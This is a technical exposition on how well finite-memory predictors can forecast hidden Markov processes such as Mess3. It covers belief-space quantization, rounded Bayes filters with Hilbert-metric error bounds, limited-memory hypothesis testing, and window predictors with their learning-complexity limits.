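The asymptotic rates give little information about very small memories, so a coarse division of Mess3's belief space is a useful example. The simplest has three cells, with beliefs grouped by their most likely state. By symmetry, the average belief in each cell assigns a probability of about 0.873 to that cell's state and splits the rest evenly between the other two.

The cell containing the observer's belief can differ from the latest symbol. After a long run of As, a single B leaves the observer with a belief of about (0.57, 0.40, 0.04), so A is still the most likely state. A forecaster who uses the three-cell label treats this B as a probable error, whereas one who remembers only the latest symbol has to treat it like any other B.

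A finer division separates confident beliefs from doubtful ones. Three corner cells contain the beliefs that give one state a probability above 3/4, and the observer's belief is in one of them about 77% of the time. Splitting the rest of the triangle by the most likely state adds three cells, for a total of six. Splitting it by the second most likely state as well adds six cells instead of three, for a total of nine. The average belief in the cell outside the corners where A is most likely and B is second is about (0.56, 0.38, 0.06).

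The table compares these divisions with memories that store recent symbols. The figures for cells are approximate and come from summing over strings of four symbols, with an allowance for earlier symbols.

| Feature | Number of values | Entropy (bits) | One-step loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| latest symbol | 3 | 1.58 | 0.092 |
| most likely state | 3 | 1.58 | 0.060 |
| most likely state, and whether it is above 3/4 | 6 | 2.4 | 0.020 |
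| last two symbols | 9 | 2.82 | 0.028 |
| nine cells | 9 | 2.6 | 0.005 |

There are nine cells and nine possible values for the last two symbols, but the cells lose less than a fifth as much, and their labels have lower entropy. If the last two symbols were A and then B, the probability of state B is about 0.42 when the symbol before them was A, and about 0.86 when it was B. A forecaster who remembers only two symbols must give the same forecast in both cases, but the two cases fall in different cells.

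The nine cells also work well for predicting longer futures. They lose about 0.035 bits of information about the hidden state, so they lose at most that much about the whole future. The excess entropy of Mess3 is about 0.57 bits, so the nine cells keep more than 90% of the past's information about the future.

### Fitting the cells to the beliefs

A uniform grid uses as many cells for rare beliefs as for common ones. Quantization theory, the study of how best to represent a random point by one of N fixed points, shows how much a better arrangement can improve on this. It usually measures error by squared distance, which is suitable here because the information lost about the hidden state is closely tied to the mean squared distance between a belief and its cell's average. *On the Construction of Polar Codes for Channels with Moderate Input Alphabet Sizes* (Tal, 2015) proves that the loss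 in nats is at least half this mean squared distance. When beliefs give every state a probability of at least c, the loss is at most the mean squared distance divided by c, by the bound derived above.

If the beliefs have an ordinary probability density f in d dimensions, a theorem of Zador gives the smallest possible squared error. Kesseböhmer, Niemann and Zhu (2022), in *Quantization dimensions of compactly supported probability measures via Rényi dimensions*, state it in a form that, for squared error, implies

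N^(2/d) × error → C × (∫ f^(d/(d+2)))^((d+2)/d),

where C depends only on d. The exponent is the same as for a uniform grid. Fitting the cells to the density reduces only the constant, and it saves most when the beliefs concentrate in a small part of the space.

On a fractal, fitting the cells can improve the exponent as well. The quantization dimension Q is the number for which the smallest squared error with N points falls as N^(−2/Q). It is never larger than the box-counting dimension. Graf and Luschgy found a formula for fractals made of separate smaller copies of themselves. If copy i has probability pᵢ and is smaller than the whole by a factor rᵢ, then for squared error

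Σ (pᵢ rᵢ²)^(Q/(Q+2)) = 1.

For the Sierpinski triangle with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the solution is Q = 1.30, compared with D₀ = 1.585 and D₁ = 0.922. The squared error falls as N^(−1.26) with a uniform grid and as N^(−1.54) with the best cells. If all three copies are equally likely, Q equals D₀ and using the best cells does not change the exponent. *Quantization dimensions for the bi-Lipschitz recurrent Iterated function systems* (2022) shows more generally that Q lies between the box-counting dimension and the Hausdorff dimension of the distribution. The Hausdorff dimension equals D₁ in this example.

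A simple procedure finds cells that achieve the best exponent. It starts with one large cube and keeps splitting any cube for which the probability inside it, multiplied by the square of its side, is above a threshold. This leaves large cells where beliefs are rare and small ones where they are common. Kesseböhmer and colleagues prove that this sort of adaptive division is optimal in its upper exponential rate. A uniform grid has less of a disadvantage when entropy is the measure of memory, because its rarely used cells add almost nothing to the entropy.

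Uneven cells also solve the problem at the boundary. An error of Δp in a small probability p causes a loss of about (Δp)²/p, so the spacing should shrink in proportion to √p. Grid points at the squares 0, 1/m², 4/m², 9/m² and so on have this spacing, which makes the loss about the same everywhere. *Capacity of Noisy Permutation Channels* (2021) uses such a grid to show that a number of points proportional to δ^(−(n−1)/2) is enough to bring every belief about n states within a divergence of δ nats from one of them. *Ratio Covers of Convex Sets and Optimal Mixture Density Estimation* (2026) takes a lower bound of (1/(8δ))^((n−1)/2) points from a doctoral thesis by Tang, so the exponent cannot be improved. The slower rate in the middle column of the earlier table is therefore partly due to the use of uniform grids. With uneven cells, N labels achieve a loss of order N^(−2/(n−1)) even for beliefs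 whose probabilities reach zero.

Another way to build the cells is to start with many and merge them. Kartowsky and Tal (2017), in *Greedy-Merge Degrading has Optimal Power-Law*, study this for communication channels, where a receiver sees one of many outputs and infers which of n inputs was sent. The input corresponds to the hidden state and the output to the past. Their algorithm repeatedly merges the two outputs whose merger loses the least information about the input. Merging down to N outputs loses at most a constant times N^(−2/(n−1)), whatever the distribution of beliefs. The bound does not depend on the original number of outputs, so it also covers infinitely many beliefs if they are first rounded to a finite set, however fine.

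Greedy merging does not always give the best cells. Kartowsky and Tal give an example with two states and four equally likely beliefs, which assign the first state probabilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. To reduce these to two labels, the algorithm first merges the middle two beliefs and then adds one of the outer beliefs to that pair, for a total loss of 0.16 nats. Merging the two lower beliefs and the two upper ones loses 0.13 nats. Choosing labels partly at random would not help, because some fixed division of the outputs always achieves the smallest loss for a given number of labels, according to an earlier result that Tal quotes.

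### Which bounds are exact

The exponent 2/(n − 1) cannot be improved for the worst distributions of beliefs. Tal constructs channels whose beliefs form an even grid over the whole space, and shows that replacing these beliefs with any N labels loses at least a constant times N^(−2/(n−1)). With 16 states, keeping the loss to 0.00001 nats would take about 10²³ labels. This bound concerns information about the hidden state, but a forecaster needs only the part that affects future symbols.

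The dimension bounds are only upper bounds on the number of cells needed, so fewer cells may be enough. The two-state model of a biased coin is an extreme case, where a fine grid has many occupied cells but a forecaster with a single cell predicts just as accurately.

Mess3 allows a matching lower bound because the next-symbol forecasts from two beliefs differ by 0.65875 times the difference between the beliefs. Applying Tal's inequality to the next symbol instead of the hidden state shows that the one-step loss is at least 0.217 times the mean squared distance between a belief and its cell's average. The whole-future loss is at least the one-step loss and at most the mean squared distance divided by 0.0049. Both losses therefore fall at the same rate as the mean squared distance, which is N^(−2/Q) for the best N cells. No other feature with N values can improve on that exponent, since the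 same lower bound applies to any way of grouping the pasts.

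## Keeping a finite memory up to date

A forecaster who keeps only a cell label cannot always work out the next label. Suppose that Mess3 has emitted a long run of As. The exact belief is then about (0.989, 0.005, 0.005). After a long run of Bs followed by two As, it is (0.877, 0.107, 0.016). Both beliefs lie in the corner cell where A has a probability above 3/4, so they have the same label. If the next symbol is B, the first belief becomes (0.570, 0.395, 0.035), with A still most probable, and the second becomes (0.324, 0.650, 0.026), with B most probable. The two beliefs are then in different cells, although the old label and the new symbol were the same.

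The losses in the previous section apply to a predictor that tracks the exact belief and reads off its cell, which takes unlimited memory. A finite-state predictor must update its memory using only its current memory state and the new symbol.

### Rounding after every update

The simplest way to build such a predictor is to treat each memory state as if it were one particular belief. This is a rounded Bayes filter, and it works as follows:

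1. Choose K representative beliefs, and store the number of one of them.
2. When a symbol arrives, apply Bayes' rule to the stored representative.
3. Find the representative nearest to the result, store its number, and wait for the next symbol.

There are only K representatives and a few symbols, so the designer can do all these calculations in advance and store the results in a table for the machine to use. The table below is for Mess3, with the average belief in each of the nine cells as that cell's representative. "A" stands for the corner cell where the probability of A is above 3/4, and "A then B" for the cell outside the corners where A is most likely and B is second. Exchanging the letters gives the other six rows.

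| Memory state | after symbol A | after symbol B | after symbol C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A then B | A then C |
| A then B | A | B | C then A |
| B then A | A | B | C then B |

A single B after a confident A makes the machine doubtful, and a second B convinces it that the state has moved.

The nine memory states and three hidden states together form a 27-state Markov chain, whose long-run probabilities give the machine's exact performance. The uncertainty about the next symbol is 1.1527 bits, so the one-step loss is about 0.008 bits. The nine cell labels lose 0.005 bits when computed from the exact belief, so about 0.003 bits of the machine's loss comes from having to update its own memory. A memory of the last two symbols also has nine states and updates itself, but it loses 0.028 bits.

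### Correcting the stored forecasts

The pasts that lead the machine to a memory state differ from those that lead the exact belief into the corresponding cell. In the opening example, the machine moves to "A then B" in both cases, although B is more probable than A under the exact belief in the second case. When the machine is in that state, the hidden state is A with probability 0.53 and B with probability 0.41, whereas the probabilities in the representative belief are 0.56 and 0.38.

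The forecast for each memory state should therefore be the average forecast over the pasts that lead to that state. By Feng and Meng's result, any divergence between this average and the stored forecast is extra log loss. Replacing the stored forecast with the average removes the divergence, so it cannot raise the loss. The designer can calculate the average from the long-run probabilities of the 27 combinations, or estimate it by recording which symbols follow each memory state in a long sample. For the nine-state machine, the correction lowers the loss by only about 0.0003 bits.

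The guarantee applies to the forecasts as long as the table of moves stays fixed. If the designer also uses the corrected beliefs as new representatives, some moves may change, and the new machine may be better or worse than the old one.

### How far rounding errors can build up

Each rounding adds a new error to whatever remains of the old ones. Suppose that, by some measure of distance, rounding moves a belief by at most ε, and every application of Bayes' rule shrinks the distance between two beliefs by a factor of at least τ, where τ is below one. If the machine's belief is at distance e from the exact one, then after one more symbol the distance is at most τe + ε. Starting from no error, the total after many symbols is at most

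ε + τε + τ²ε + … = ε/(1 − τ).

The difficulty is finding a distance for which such a τ exists. Total variation distance does not work, because a surprising symbol magnifies small probabilities. In the opening example, the distance between the two beliefs rises from 0.11 to 0.26 after the B.

The Hilbert projective metric solves this problem by comparing ratios. For two beliefs p and q, it is

d(p, q) = ln max(pᵢ/qᵢ) − ln min(pᵢ/qᵢ),

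where the maximum and minimum are over the hidden states. Multiplying all of p by the same number leaves d unchanged, so rescaling a belief to sum to one has no effect. Multiplying each state's probability by the chance that the state emits the observed symbol has no effect either, because both beliefs receive the same factor and it cancels in the ratio. For Mess3, that leaves only the blurring caused by the hidden move, which brings the beliefs closer. In the opening example, the Hilbert distance falls from 3.12 to 1.06 when the B arrives, even as the total variation distance more than doubles.

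Birkhoff proved that a matrix of positive numbers always shrinks this distance, and found the factor. Cohen and Fausti (2023), in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, give a self-contained proof. Let Δ be the greatest Hilbert distance between any two beliefs after the matrix has acted on them. The Birkhoff coefficient is then

τ = tanh(Δ/4).

For Mess3, the beliefs that stay furthest apart are those that start out certain of different states. A hidden move turns two such beliefs into (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.9, 0.05). The ratios between their corresponding entries range from 1/18 to 18, so Δ = 2 ln 18 and τ = (18 − 1)/(18 + 1) = 17/19. The factor 1/(1 − τ) is 9.5, so the accumulated rounding error is at most 9.5 times the error from a single rounding.

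The Hilbert distance d between p and q also limits the loss. Adding the divergences between p and q in both directions gives Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ/qᵢ). The positive differences add up to the total variation distance t, the negative ones add up to −t, and the logarithms span a range of d, so the sum is at most td. Grouping the states into two sets shows that t is at most tanh(d/4), so the divergence in either direction is at most d²/4 nats. If each rounding moves a Mess3 belief by at most 0.01 in Hilbert distance, the total error is at most 0.095, and the whole-future loss is at most 0.0023 nats, or 0.0033 bits.

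The earlier results on cells can be extended to machines that update themselves. Suppose every entry of the matrices T(x) is positive, so that every belief gives each state a probability of at least some c > 0. The machine keeps one representative from each cell of size ε that the exact beliefs occupy. Applying Bayes' rule to a representative gives another belief that the exact observer could hold. That belief also lies in an occupied cell, so no further representatives are needed. Rounding within a cell moves a belief by at most 2ε/c in Hilbert distance, and the loss is at most (ε/(c(1 − τ)))² nats. The loss of a machine with N states therefore falls at least as fast as N^(−2/D₀), the rate established for cell labels.

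The constant can be very large. For Mess3 with cells of size 0.001, the formula gives 3.8 nats, which is more information than the past contains about the future. Spacing the representatives evenly in Hilbert distance avoids dividing by c and gives much better guarantees.

### Why the worst case is rare

Errors shrink as slowly as to 17/19 of their size only when the observer is almost evenly divided between two states and has nearly ruled out the third. For the errors to grow 9.5-fold, this would have to happen after every symbol, and every rounding would have to push in the same direction. But the next symbol usually resolves the uncertainty between the two states. From "A then B", the machine moves to a corner about 85% of the time. During a run of As, each further A reduces a small error in the belief to less than a tenth of its size.

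Areas in the triangle of Mess3 beliefs shrink by an average factor of 2^(−4.74) per symbol (see the previous section). If both directions shrink equally, a small error falls to about a fifth of its size at each step, so what remains of all past errors adds up to only about 1.25 times the latest one. This estimate is rough because occasional steps magnify errors, but it is consistent with the small loss from self-updating in the nine-state machine.

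*Analyticity of Entropy Rate of Continuous-State Hidden Markov Chains* (2012) handles such occasional growth by grouping symbols into blocks. The ordinary distance between two beliefs can grow at some steps, but it must eventually shrink because it is at most a constant times their Hilbert distance. In continuous time, *Exponential contractions and robustness for approximate Wonham filters* (2023) derives an explicit rate of contraction in the Hilbert metric for an observer who tracks a hidden state through a noisy signal.

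### Boyen and Koller's bound on the average error

In *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, Boyen and Koller (1998) studied the same build-up of errors in systems whose exact belief is too large to store. Their examples include a freeway with many vehicles, where the belief must assign a probability to every combination of positions and speeds. Their method updates an approximate belief by Bayes' rule and then replaces the result with a simpler belief, for instance by treating the vehicles as independent. Rounding the belief to one of K representatives is a special case of this method.

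They measure error by the divergence D from the exact belief to the approximate one. An observation can increase this divergence, but it does not do so on average, if the average is over the symbols that the process really produces. A hidden move reduces it by a factor of at least 1 − γ, where the mixing rate γ is

γ = min over pairs of states i, j of Σₖ min(Tᵢₖ, Tⱼₖ).

The minimal mixing rate is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states. For Mess3, it is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15. At each step, the hidden state stays put with probability 0.85 and is redrawn uniformly from all three states with probability 0.15. A redraw removes any disagreement between two beliefs, so at most 85% of their divergence survives the step. Boyen and Koller's proof splits any transition matrix in a similar way.

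If each simplification raises the divergence from the exact belief by at most ε, the expected divergence is at most ε/γ at all times, or 6.7ε for Mess3. The condition holds if simplification never lowers any state's log probability by more than ε, and the designer can check this without knowing the exact belief. With Hilbert roundings of 0.01, this guarantees an average divergence below 0.067 nats. This bound is much weaker than the 0.0023 nats found above because it is proportional to ε instead of ε².

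But the mixing rate can still guarantee contraction in some cases where zero transition probabilities prevent the Birkhoff coefficient from doing so. Suppose that a hidden state moves around a cycle of three states, staying or advancing with equal probability at each step. Every state has one impossible destination, so a belief that was certain of one state rules out another after the move, and τ is one. Any two states share a destination that each reaches with probability 1/2, so γ is 1/2.

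The theorem requires γ to be positive and bounds only the average error. After an improbable sequence of symbols, the error may be much larger. The mixing rate can be tiny in a large system even when each part mixes quickly. Boyen and Koller consider N two-valued variables, each of which flips with probability δ at every step. Each variable has a mixing rate of 2δ, but the rate for the whole system is at most (4δ)^(N/2). With 20 variables and δ = 0.1, the rate is 0.2 for each variable and about 0.0001 for the whole system, so the bound on the total error is nearly 10,000ε.

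They recover the higher rate when the approximate belief treats the variables as independent, even if the exact belief does not. If the variables interact, with each depending on at most r others and influencing at most q, the rate is at least (γ/r)^q, where γ is now the lowest mixing rate of any single variable's transition. In tests on models of a water purification plant and freeway traffic, the method was orders of magnitude faster than exact updating and only slightly less accurate.

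### Symbols that correct errors

Boyen and Koller rely on the hidden state to forget, and use the symbols only to the extent that they do no harm on average. Informative symbols also reduce errors. Let b be the exact belief about the state that emits the next symbol, and b′ a mistaken one. Averaged over the symbol, the divergence after the observation equals

D(b‖b′) − D(forecast from b‖forecast from b′).

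When an observer's forecast is mistaken, their log loss increases and the average error in their belief falls by the same amount. An observer who starts with a wrong belief but updates it exactly therefore incurs a total extra log loss of at most the initial D(b‖b′), however long the sequence. For an observer of Mess3 who starts with even odds when the state is in fact known, the total is at most 1.585 bits.

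*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) builds on this identity. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a hidden Markov model in which someone also chooses actions. The paper assumes that different beliefs always give noticeably different forecasts, and proves that errors then decay exponentially, even if the hidden state's dependence on its past never fades. The proof tracks the average square root of the divergence, because the divergence itself need not shrink by a fixed factor at each step. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) shows that an observation can leave at least half of an error in place, even when symbols identify the state except with a small probability δ. The paper constructs two beliefs whose divergence starts at no more than 2 log(1/δ) and is still at least log(1/δ) after a particular symbol.

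Results of this kind belong to the theory of filter stability, which concerns whether observers with different starting beliefs come to agree. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024), a review, describes a general condition on how much the symbols reveal. On its own, this condition guarantees only a weak form of agreement between the observers' beliefs about the hidden state before they take the latest symbol into account. Guaranteeing such agreement after they take it into account requires further conditions.

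### Guarantees that do not need forgetting

A memory can also be useful without being compared with the exact belief. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning*, study a controller that chooses actions to earn rewards from a system it cannot fully observe. An information state is a feature of the past that predicts both the next reward and its own next value as well as the whole past does. A feature predicts its own next value this well if the controller can update it from its old value, the latest action and the latest observation, and if it predicts the next observation as well as the whole past does.

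An approximate information state meets these requirements with an error of at most ε for the reward and δ for its own next value. Subramanian and colleagues prove that a controller using it to plan can estimate the achievable total reward with an error of at most ε plus a multiple of δ for each remaining step. Following the resulting plan loses at most twice that amount of reward. A finite-state predictor updates its memory exactly, so its only errors are in its forecasts. The same reasoning gave the earlier bound of T times the one-step loss for predicting T symbols.

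This bound makes no assumption about forgetting, so it grows with the length of the plan. In endless problems, later rewards usually count for less, which keeps the total finite. Suppose that each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before and no reward exceeds 1 in size. If the controller's approximate belief always differs from the exact one by at most ε, summed over all states, the total reward falls by at most 560ε. With ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.56, while the greatest possible total is 10. An earlier bound by François-Lavet and others gives 2,000ε in this case. To apply the result to a rounded Bayes filter, the designer still has to know how far its belief can drift, which takes a contraction argument.

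### Where the contraction argument fails

Zeros in the matrices can make the Hilbert distance infinite, because one belief may rule out a state that another allows. The simple non-unifilar source has such zeros. After n 1s, the odds of V against U are n to 1, and each further 1 adds one to the odds. Two observers who put the odds at 1,000 and 2,000 move to 1,001 and 2,001, so the ratio of their odds hardly changes. No single τ below one therefore bounds the contraction for every pair of beliefs.

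The argument fails here, but the machine still works. The next 0 reveals the hidden state and removes every error, and the machine that stops counting at two can always update its count. Its one-step loss is 0.0022 bits, the same as for the corresponding division of the exact beliefs.

Slow forgetting is a more serious problem. If the hidden state of Mess3 moves to each other state with probability x, the Birkhoff coefficient is (1 − 3x)/(1 − x), and errors can grow by a factor of up to (1 − x)/(2x). This factor is 9.5 for x = 0.05 and about 500 for x = 0.001. The formula does not include the probability that a symbol matches the hidden state, because observations leave the Hilbert distance unchanged. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) trains networks on a family of Mess3 processes and varies that probability separately from x.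 Informative symbols remove some of the errors that would persist under the formula.

When the state changes slowly and each symbol gives little information about it, a rounded filter can stop working. Suppose someone picks one of two coins, which land heads with probability 0.6 and 0.4, and tosses it forever while an observer tries to work out which coin it is. The filter has three representatives, which give the first coin probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. From 0.5, one head raises the probability to 0.6, which rounds back to 0.5. From 0.8, one tail lowers it to 0.73, which rounds back to 0.8. The machine never leaves its starting state. The same happens if someone swaps the coins once in a thousand tosses. Every state can then follow every other and the contraction theorem applies, but its bound on the error is too high to be useful.

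### Better machines than a rounded filter

Moving the outer representatives to 0.4 and 0.6 fixes the machine, so that it steps up on a head and down on a tail unless it is already at that end. With the first coin, each memory state is 1.5 times as probable in the long run as the one below it. An observer who names the more likely coin in the outer states and guesses in the middle state is wrong 36.8% of the time. The stored beliefs need correcting here as well, because when the machine is in the top state, the first coin is in use with probability 0.69, not the stored 0.6.

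Hellman and Cover found the best possible error rate for this problem in 1970, and Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, set out the proof. Let g be the largest likelihood ratio that a single symbol can give in favour of the first coin, divided by the smallest. For the two coins, g = 1.5/(1/1.5) = 2.25. No machine with S states can have an error rate below

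1/(g^((S−1)/2) + 1).

For three states this is 30.8%. The reason is that adjacent memory states can differ by a factor of at most g in how strongly they favour one coin, so S states can span a factor of at most g^(S−1).

A machine can come as close as desired to this limit by updating its memory partly at random. When it is in an end state and reads a symbol that would move it back, it moves only with a small probability, so it spends nearly all its time at the ends, where its guesses are most reliable. For a very small error rate, the counter without randomness needs about twice as many states as the random machine. But the random machine takes a long time to settle, so if the coins are sometimes swapped, the probability of leaving an end state must not be too small.

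The counter is a rounded Bayes filter, so the best machine of a given size is not always a rounded Bayes filter. Hellman and Cover later showed that, for any number of states, there are problems in which every machine of that size without random updates is wrong almost half the time, while a machine with random updates is almost never wrong.

Randomness in a forecast brings no such gain, because some fixed choice is always at least as good as the average over random ones. Berg and colleagues explain why this reasoning fails for updates. If the random choices are fixed in advance, the machine treats the same symbol differently at different times, so it needs a clock to select the right rule. A clock is itself a powerful memory. Cover had shown in 1969 that a machine with a clock that isn't counted as part of its memory needs only four states to distinguish the coins with an error rate that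 tends to zero. A machine can extract random bits from the symbols it sees, but *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* (2020) points out that storing them can substantially increase the memory it needs.

Machines without randomness can also do better than simply counting heads. Counting heads over k tosses requires tracking both the heads and the tosses, which takes on the order of k² states, so with S states the error rate falls only exponentially in √S. Berg and colleagues describe a machine that instead waits for a long unbroken run of heads or tails. Such runs are rare, but each is strong evidence, and the error rate falls exponentially in S.

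How much randomness helps depends on the task. For estimating the bias of a coin, *Deterministic Finite-Memory Bias Estimation* (2022) gives a deterministic S-state machine whose mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/S, and randomness cannot improve that rate. For Mess3, randomness can improve the rate only to a limited extent, because the lower bound from the previous section applies whether or not the memory is random. With N states, the loss cannot fall faster than N^(−2/Q), and a rounded Bayes filter already guarantees N^(−2/D₀).

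## Remembering only the most recent symbols

A forecaster who remembers only the last ℓ symbols can always update their memory by adding the new symbol and dropping the oldest. This window predictor is a finite-state predictor with one memory state for each possible word of length ℓ. It needs no hidden states or Bayes' rule, because its forecast for each word is the record of what has followed that word before.

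Let h_ℓ be the uncertainty about the next symbol given the ℓ symbols before it. The best predictor that uses only those ℓ symbols has a one-step loss of h_ℓ − h, where h is the entropy rate.

### A bound that holds for every process

Two facts about these losses are enough to limit them. They never rise as ℓ grows, because an extra symbol of context cannot add uncertainty. They also add up to the excess entropy E. To see this, consider the information that the whole past holds about the next T symbols. Without the past, the uncertainty about those symbols is h₀ + h₁ + … + h_(T−1), since each one can be forecast from the ones before it. With the past, it is Th. The difference is

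(h₀ − h) + (h₁ − h) + … + (h_(T−1) − h),

and as T grows, this tends to E.

The losses for windows of length 0 to ℓ are therefore ℓ + 1 numbers that total at most E, and the last is the smallest. So

h_ℓ − h ≤ E/(ℓ + 1) ≤ log₂ n/(ℓ + 1),

where the second inequality holds for a generator with n states.

The sum holds for the simple non-unifilar source. If the last ℓ symbols include a 0, they determine the exact count of 1s since the most recent 0. If they don't, the count is at least ℓ. A window of length ℓ therefore gives the same forecasts as a counter that merges all counts from ℓ upward. The first four losses in the earlier table already add up to 0.147 bits, the excess entropy of the source.

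Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, proved a bound of this kind, E/ℓ, without assuming that the process is stationary, provided that both sides are averaged over time. They explain that a forecaster who lacks a relevant fact about the distant past will sooner or later forecast badly, and the surprising symbol then carries information about that fact. The symbol stays in the window for the next ℓ steps. Only E bits of such information exist, so the bad forecasts cannot continue indefinitely.

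The bound does not depend on how far back the relevant events lie. One example is a generator that cycles forever through a fixed binary string of length n. Its output always depends on where in the string it started, but a window of length order log n is enough to predict it well. The bound also does not depend on how much memory perfect prediction would take. Mess3 has infinite statistical complexity but an excess entropy of only 0.57 bits, so prediction from a window of 56 symbols is certain to lose no more than 0.01 bits.

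For generators with many states, this can be a better guarantee than a grid of cells gives. Suppose that a generator has 1,000 hidden states and two symbols, and that a forecaster can accept a loss of 0.1 bits. A window of 99 symbols, which takes 99 bits to store, is enough. By the lower bound on coverings given earlier, a grid would need at least 425 bits to bring every possible belief about the 1,000 states within 0.1 bits of a stored one. The window needs less because 99 symbols can lead to only a tiny part of that belief space. With three states and a permitted loss of 0.001 bits, the grid gives the better guarantee. The general bound then requires more than 1,500 symbols, while a cell label needs only log₂(1/0.001), or about ten, bits plus a constant.

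### Processes that need long windows

Sharan and colleagues also showed that no general bound can be much better. Their simplest example repeatedly emits a stretch of fresh random bits followed by a copy of the first few. If each cycle has 990 random bits and ten copied ones, each copy comes 990 places after its original, so a window of 989 symbols never contains the original when it is needed. The forecaster loses a full bit on each copy, or 0.01 bits per symbol on average. The generator has to track its place in the cycle and at most ten bits, which takes no more than about a million states, so the general bound is 0.02 bits per symbol, twice the true loss.

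Sharan and colleagues conclude from such cases that an average score hides where a predictor fails. The window predictor is as good as any other on 99% of symbols but has no useful information about the remaining 1%. They suggest scoring some predictors only at chosen moments, or giving more weight to the less common symbols, since the main message of a story is not in any one short passage.

Achieving a small excess error rate takes a longer window than achieving an equally small log loss. Pinsker's inequality turns a one-step loss of order ε² into an excess error rate of order ε, so a window of order (log n)/ε² is enough. Sharan and colleagues prove that some generators require windows of that order. Their construction is a cycle of n hidden states, each slightly more likely to emit one of the symbols 0 and 1, with the likelier symbol chosen at random for each state. A short window looks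 much the same in many parts of the cycle, so the forecaster cannot use it to determine which symbol is likelier to come next.

### What it costs to learn the forecasts

So far the forecaster has known the right forecast for each word. A forecaster who must learn them from data needs to see each common word several times, and with d symbols there are d^ℓ words of length ℓ. Sharan and colleagues prove that simple counting succeeds on a single sequence from an n-state generator when the sequence length is of order d^(cℓ), for some constant c and ℓ of order (log n)/ε.

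That is far more data than the problem requires in principle. A hidden Markov model with n states and d symbols has about n² + nd adjustable numbers, and a learner with unlimited computing power would need a sample only proportional to this. Han, Jiang and Wu (2024), in *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory*, showed that when the numbers of states and symbols are fixed, the best possible learner's extra log loss falls in proportion to (log T)/T for a sample of T symbols. The best earlier guarantee came from windows and fell only as 1/log T. Their method averages over possible hidden-state sequences by dynamic programming, in time polynomial in T, but the exponent of T grows with the square of the number of states.

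Windows look better when the generator is large and the learner's computing time is limited. Sharan and colleagues prove that, if a certain puzzle is hard, every efficient learner needs about as much data as simple counting does. The puzzle hides a secret string of v bits. The process names k of the bits at random, some negated, using an alphabet of 2v symbols. It then emits m parity checks, each recording whether the sum of some subset of the named bits is odd. Some of the time it emits random bits instead. Only the parity checks are predictable, and predicting them requires knowing the secret string.

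The generator has to store the m check bits while it outputs the k secret bits, so log₂ n is roughly m. A forecaster that cannot predict the check bits loses about m/(k + m) bits per symbol, and setting k to about (log₂ n)/ε makes this loss about ε. The hardness assumption is that no efficient algorithm can detect the secret without about v^(r/2) samples, where r is a fixed fraction of k. The required data therefore grows as d^(c(log n)/ε), with the same form of exponent as for counting.

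Feldman and others had proposed this assumption and proved it for algorithms that have access only to averages over the data. Kothari and others later proved a version for the sum-of-squares method, a powerful family of algorithms based on convex optimization. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) notes that such results establish nothing definite about unrestricted algorithms.

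The assumption still stands when a fixed share of the checks is wrong and the algorithm must run in polynomial time, which is the case that matters here. Basu, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Random Planted CSPs below the n^(k/2) Threshold*, recover the secret from fewer samples, but their algorithm takes more than polynomial time, and its tradeoff between time and samples is the one researchers had conjectured to be the best possible. For the related task of proving that random constraints have no good solution, *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* (2026) treats the corresponding threshold as an open conjecture.

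But the evidence for it has weakened, because an efficient algorithm can get below the threshold when errors grow rarer as the secret gets longer. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) considers checks on k bits with an error rate of v^(−δ). For δ between 0 and 1, its best algorithm needs about v^(δ + (k−1)(1−δ)) samples, which is below v^(k/2) when δ is above 1/2. With k = 10 and an error rate of v^(−0.75), it needs about v³ samples instead of v⁵. The algorithm looks for sets of checks in which every secret bit cancels, so that only the errors remain. Two standard ways of predicting hardness, including one based on sum-of-squares, wrongly suggest that no efficient algorithm can get below the threshold at any error rate. They miss algorithms that rely on exact linear algebra, which applies here because parity checks are linear equations.

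For small alphabets, Sharan and colleagues rely on a different problem, learning a parity of many random bits from noisy examples. The fastest known algorithm for k bits takes time of order 2^(k/log k), slightly less than exponential, so the resulting lower bound is slightly below the time that counting takes. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, 2026) achieves the same speed for the harder task of certifying that no secret fits random data. Sum-of-squares methods cannot match this speed. The result holds even when errors are common, so noise alone does not rule out faster methods outside the sum-of-squares family.

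Han and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from cryptographic assumptions. If the number of states grows slightly faster than log T, no polynomial-time learner can make its extra loss much smaller than (log n)/(log T log log T), even with only two symbols. A window predictor's extra loss is within a factor of about log log T of this bound.

### Exponential decay for a fixed process

The bound E/(ℓ + 1) falls slowly because it has to hold for every process. For a fixed generator, the loss usually falls exponentially eventually, because the starting belief has less influence on later beliefs as more symbols are observed.

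The window forecast is what an observer would give if they had held the long-run probabilities π as their belief ℓ symbols ago and had updated it exactly since. The ideal observer also updated on those ℓ symbols, but started from a better belief. For a generator whose hidden moves are all possible, each update shrinks the Hilbert distance between the two beliefs by at least the Birkhoff coefficient τ. The loss is at most a quarter of the squared distance, so the guarantee improves by a factor of τ² with each symbol. For Mess3, τ is 17/19. After the first update the distance is at most ln 18, which gives

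h_ℓ − h ≤ (ln 18)²/4 × (17/19)^(2(ℓ−1)) nats.

This falls by 20% per symbol but starts above two nats. It is better than E/(ℓ + 1) only for windows of 23 or more symbols.

*Exponential Bounds for Convergence of Entropy Rate Approximations in Hidden Markov Models* (Travers, 2012) proves exponential decay without requiring positive transition probabilities. It assumes a much weaker condition, path-mergeability, which means that for every pair of hidden states there is some word the model can emit from either one and end in the same state. The simple non-unifilar source, for which the contraction argument in the previous section fails, meets this condition because it can emit a 1 and end in V whether it starts in U or in V.

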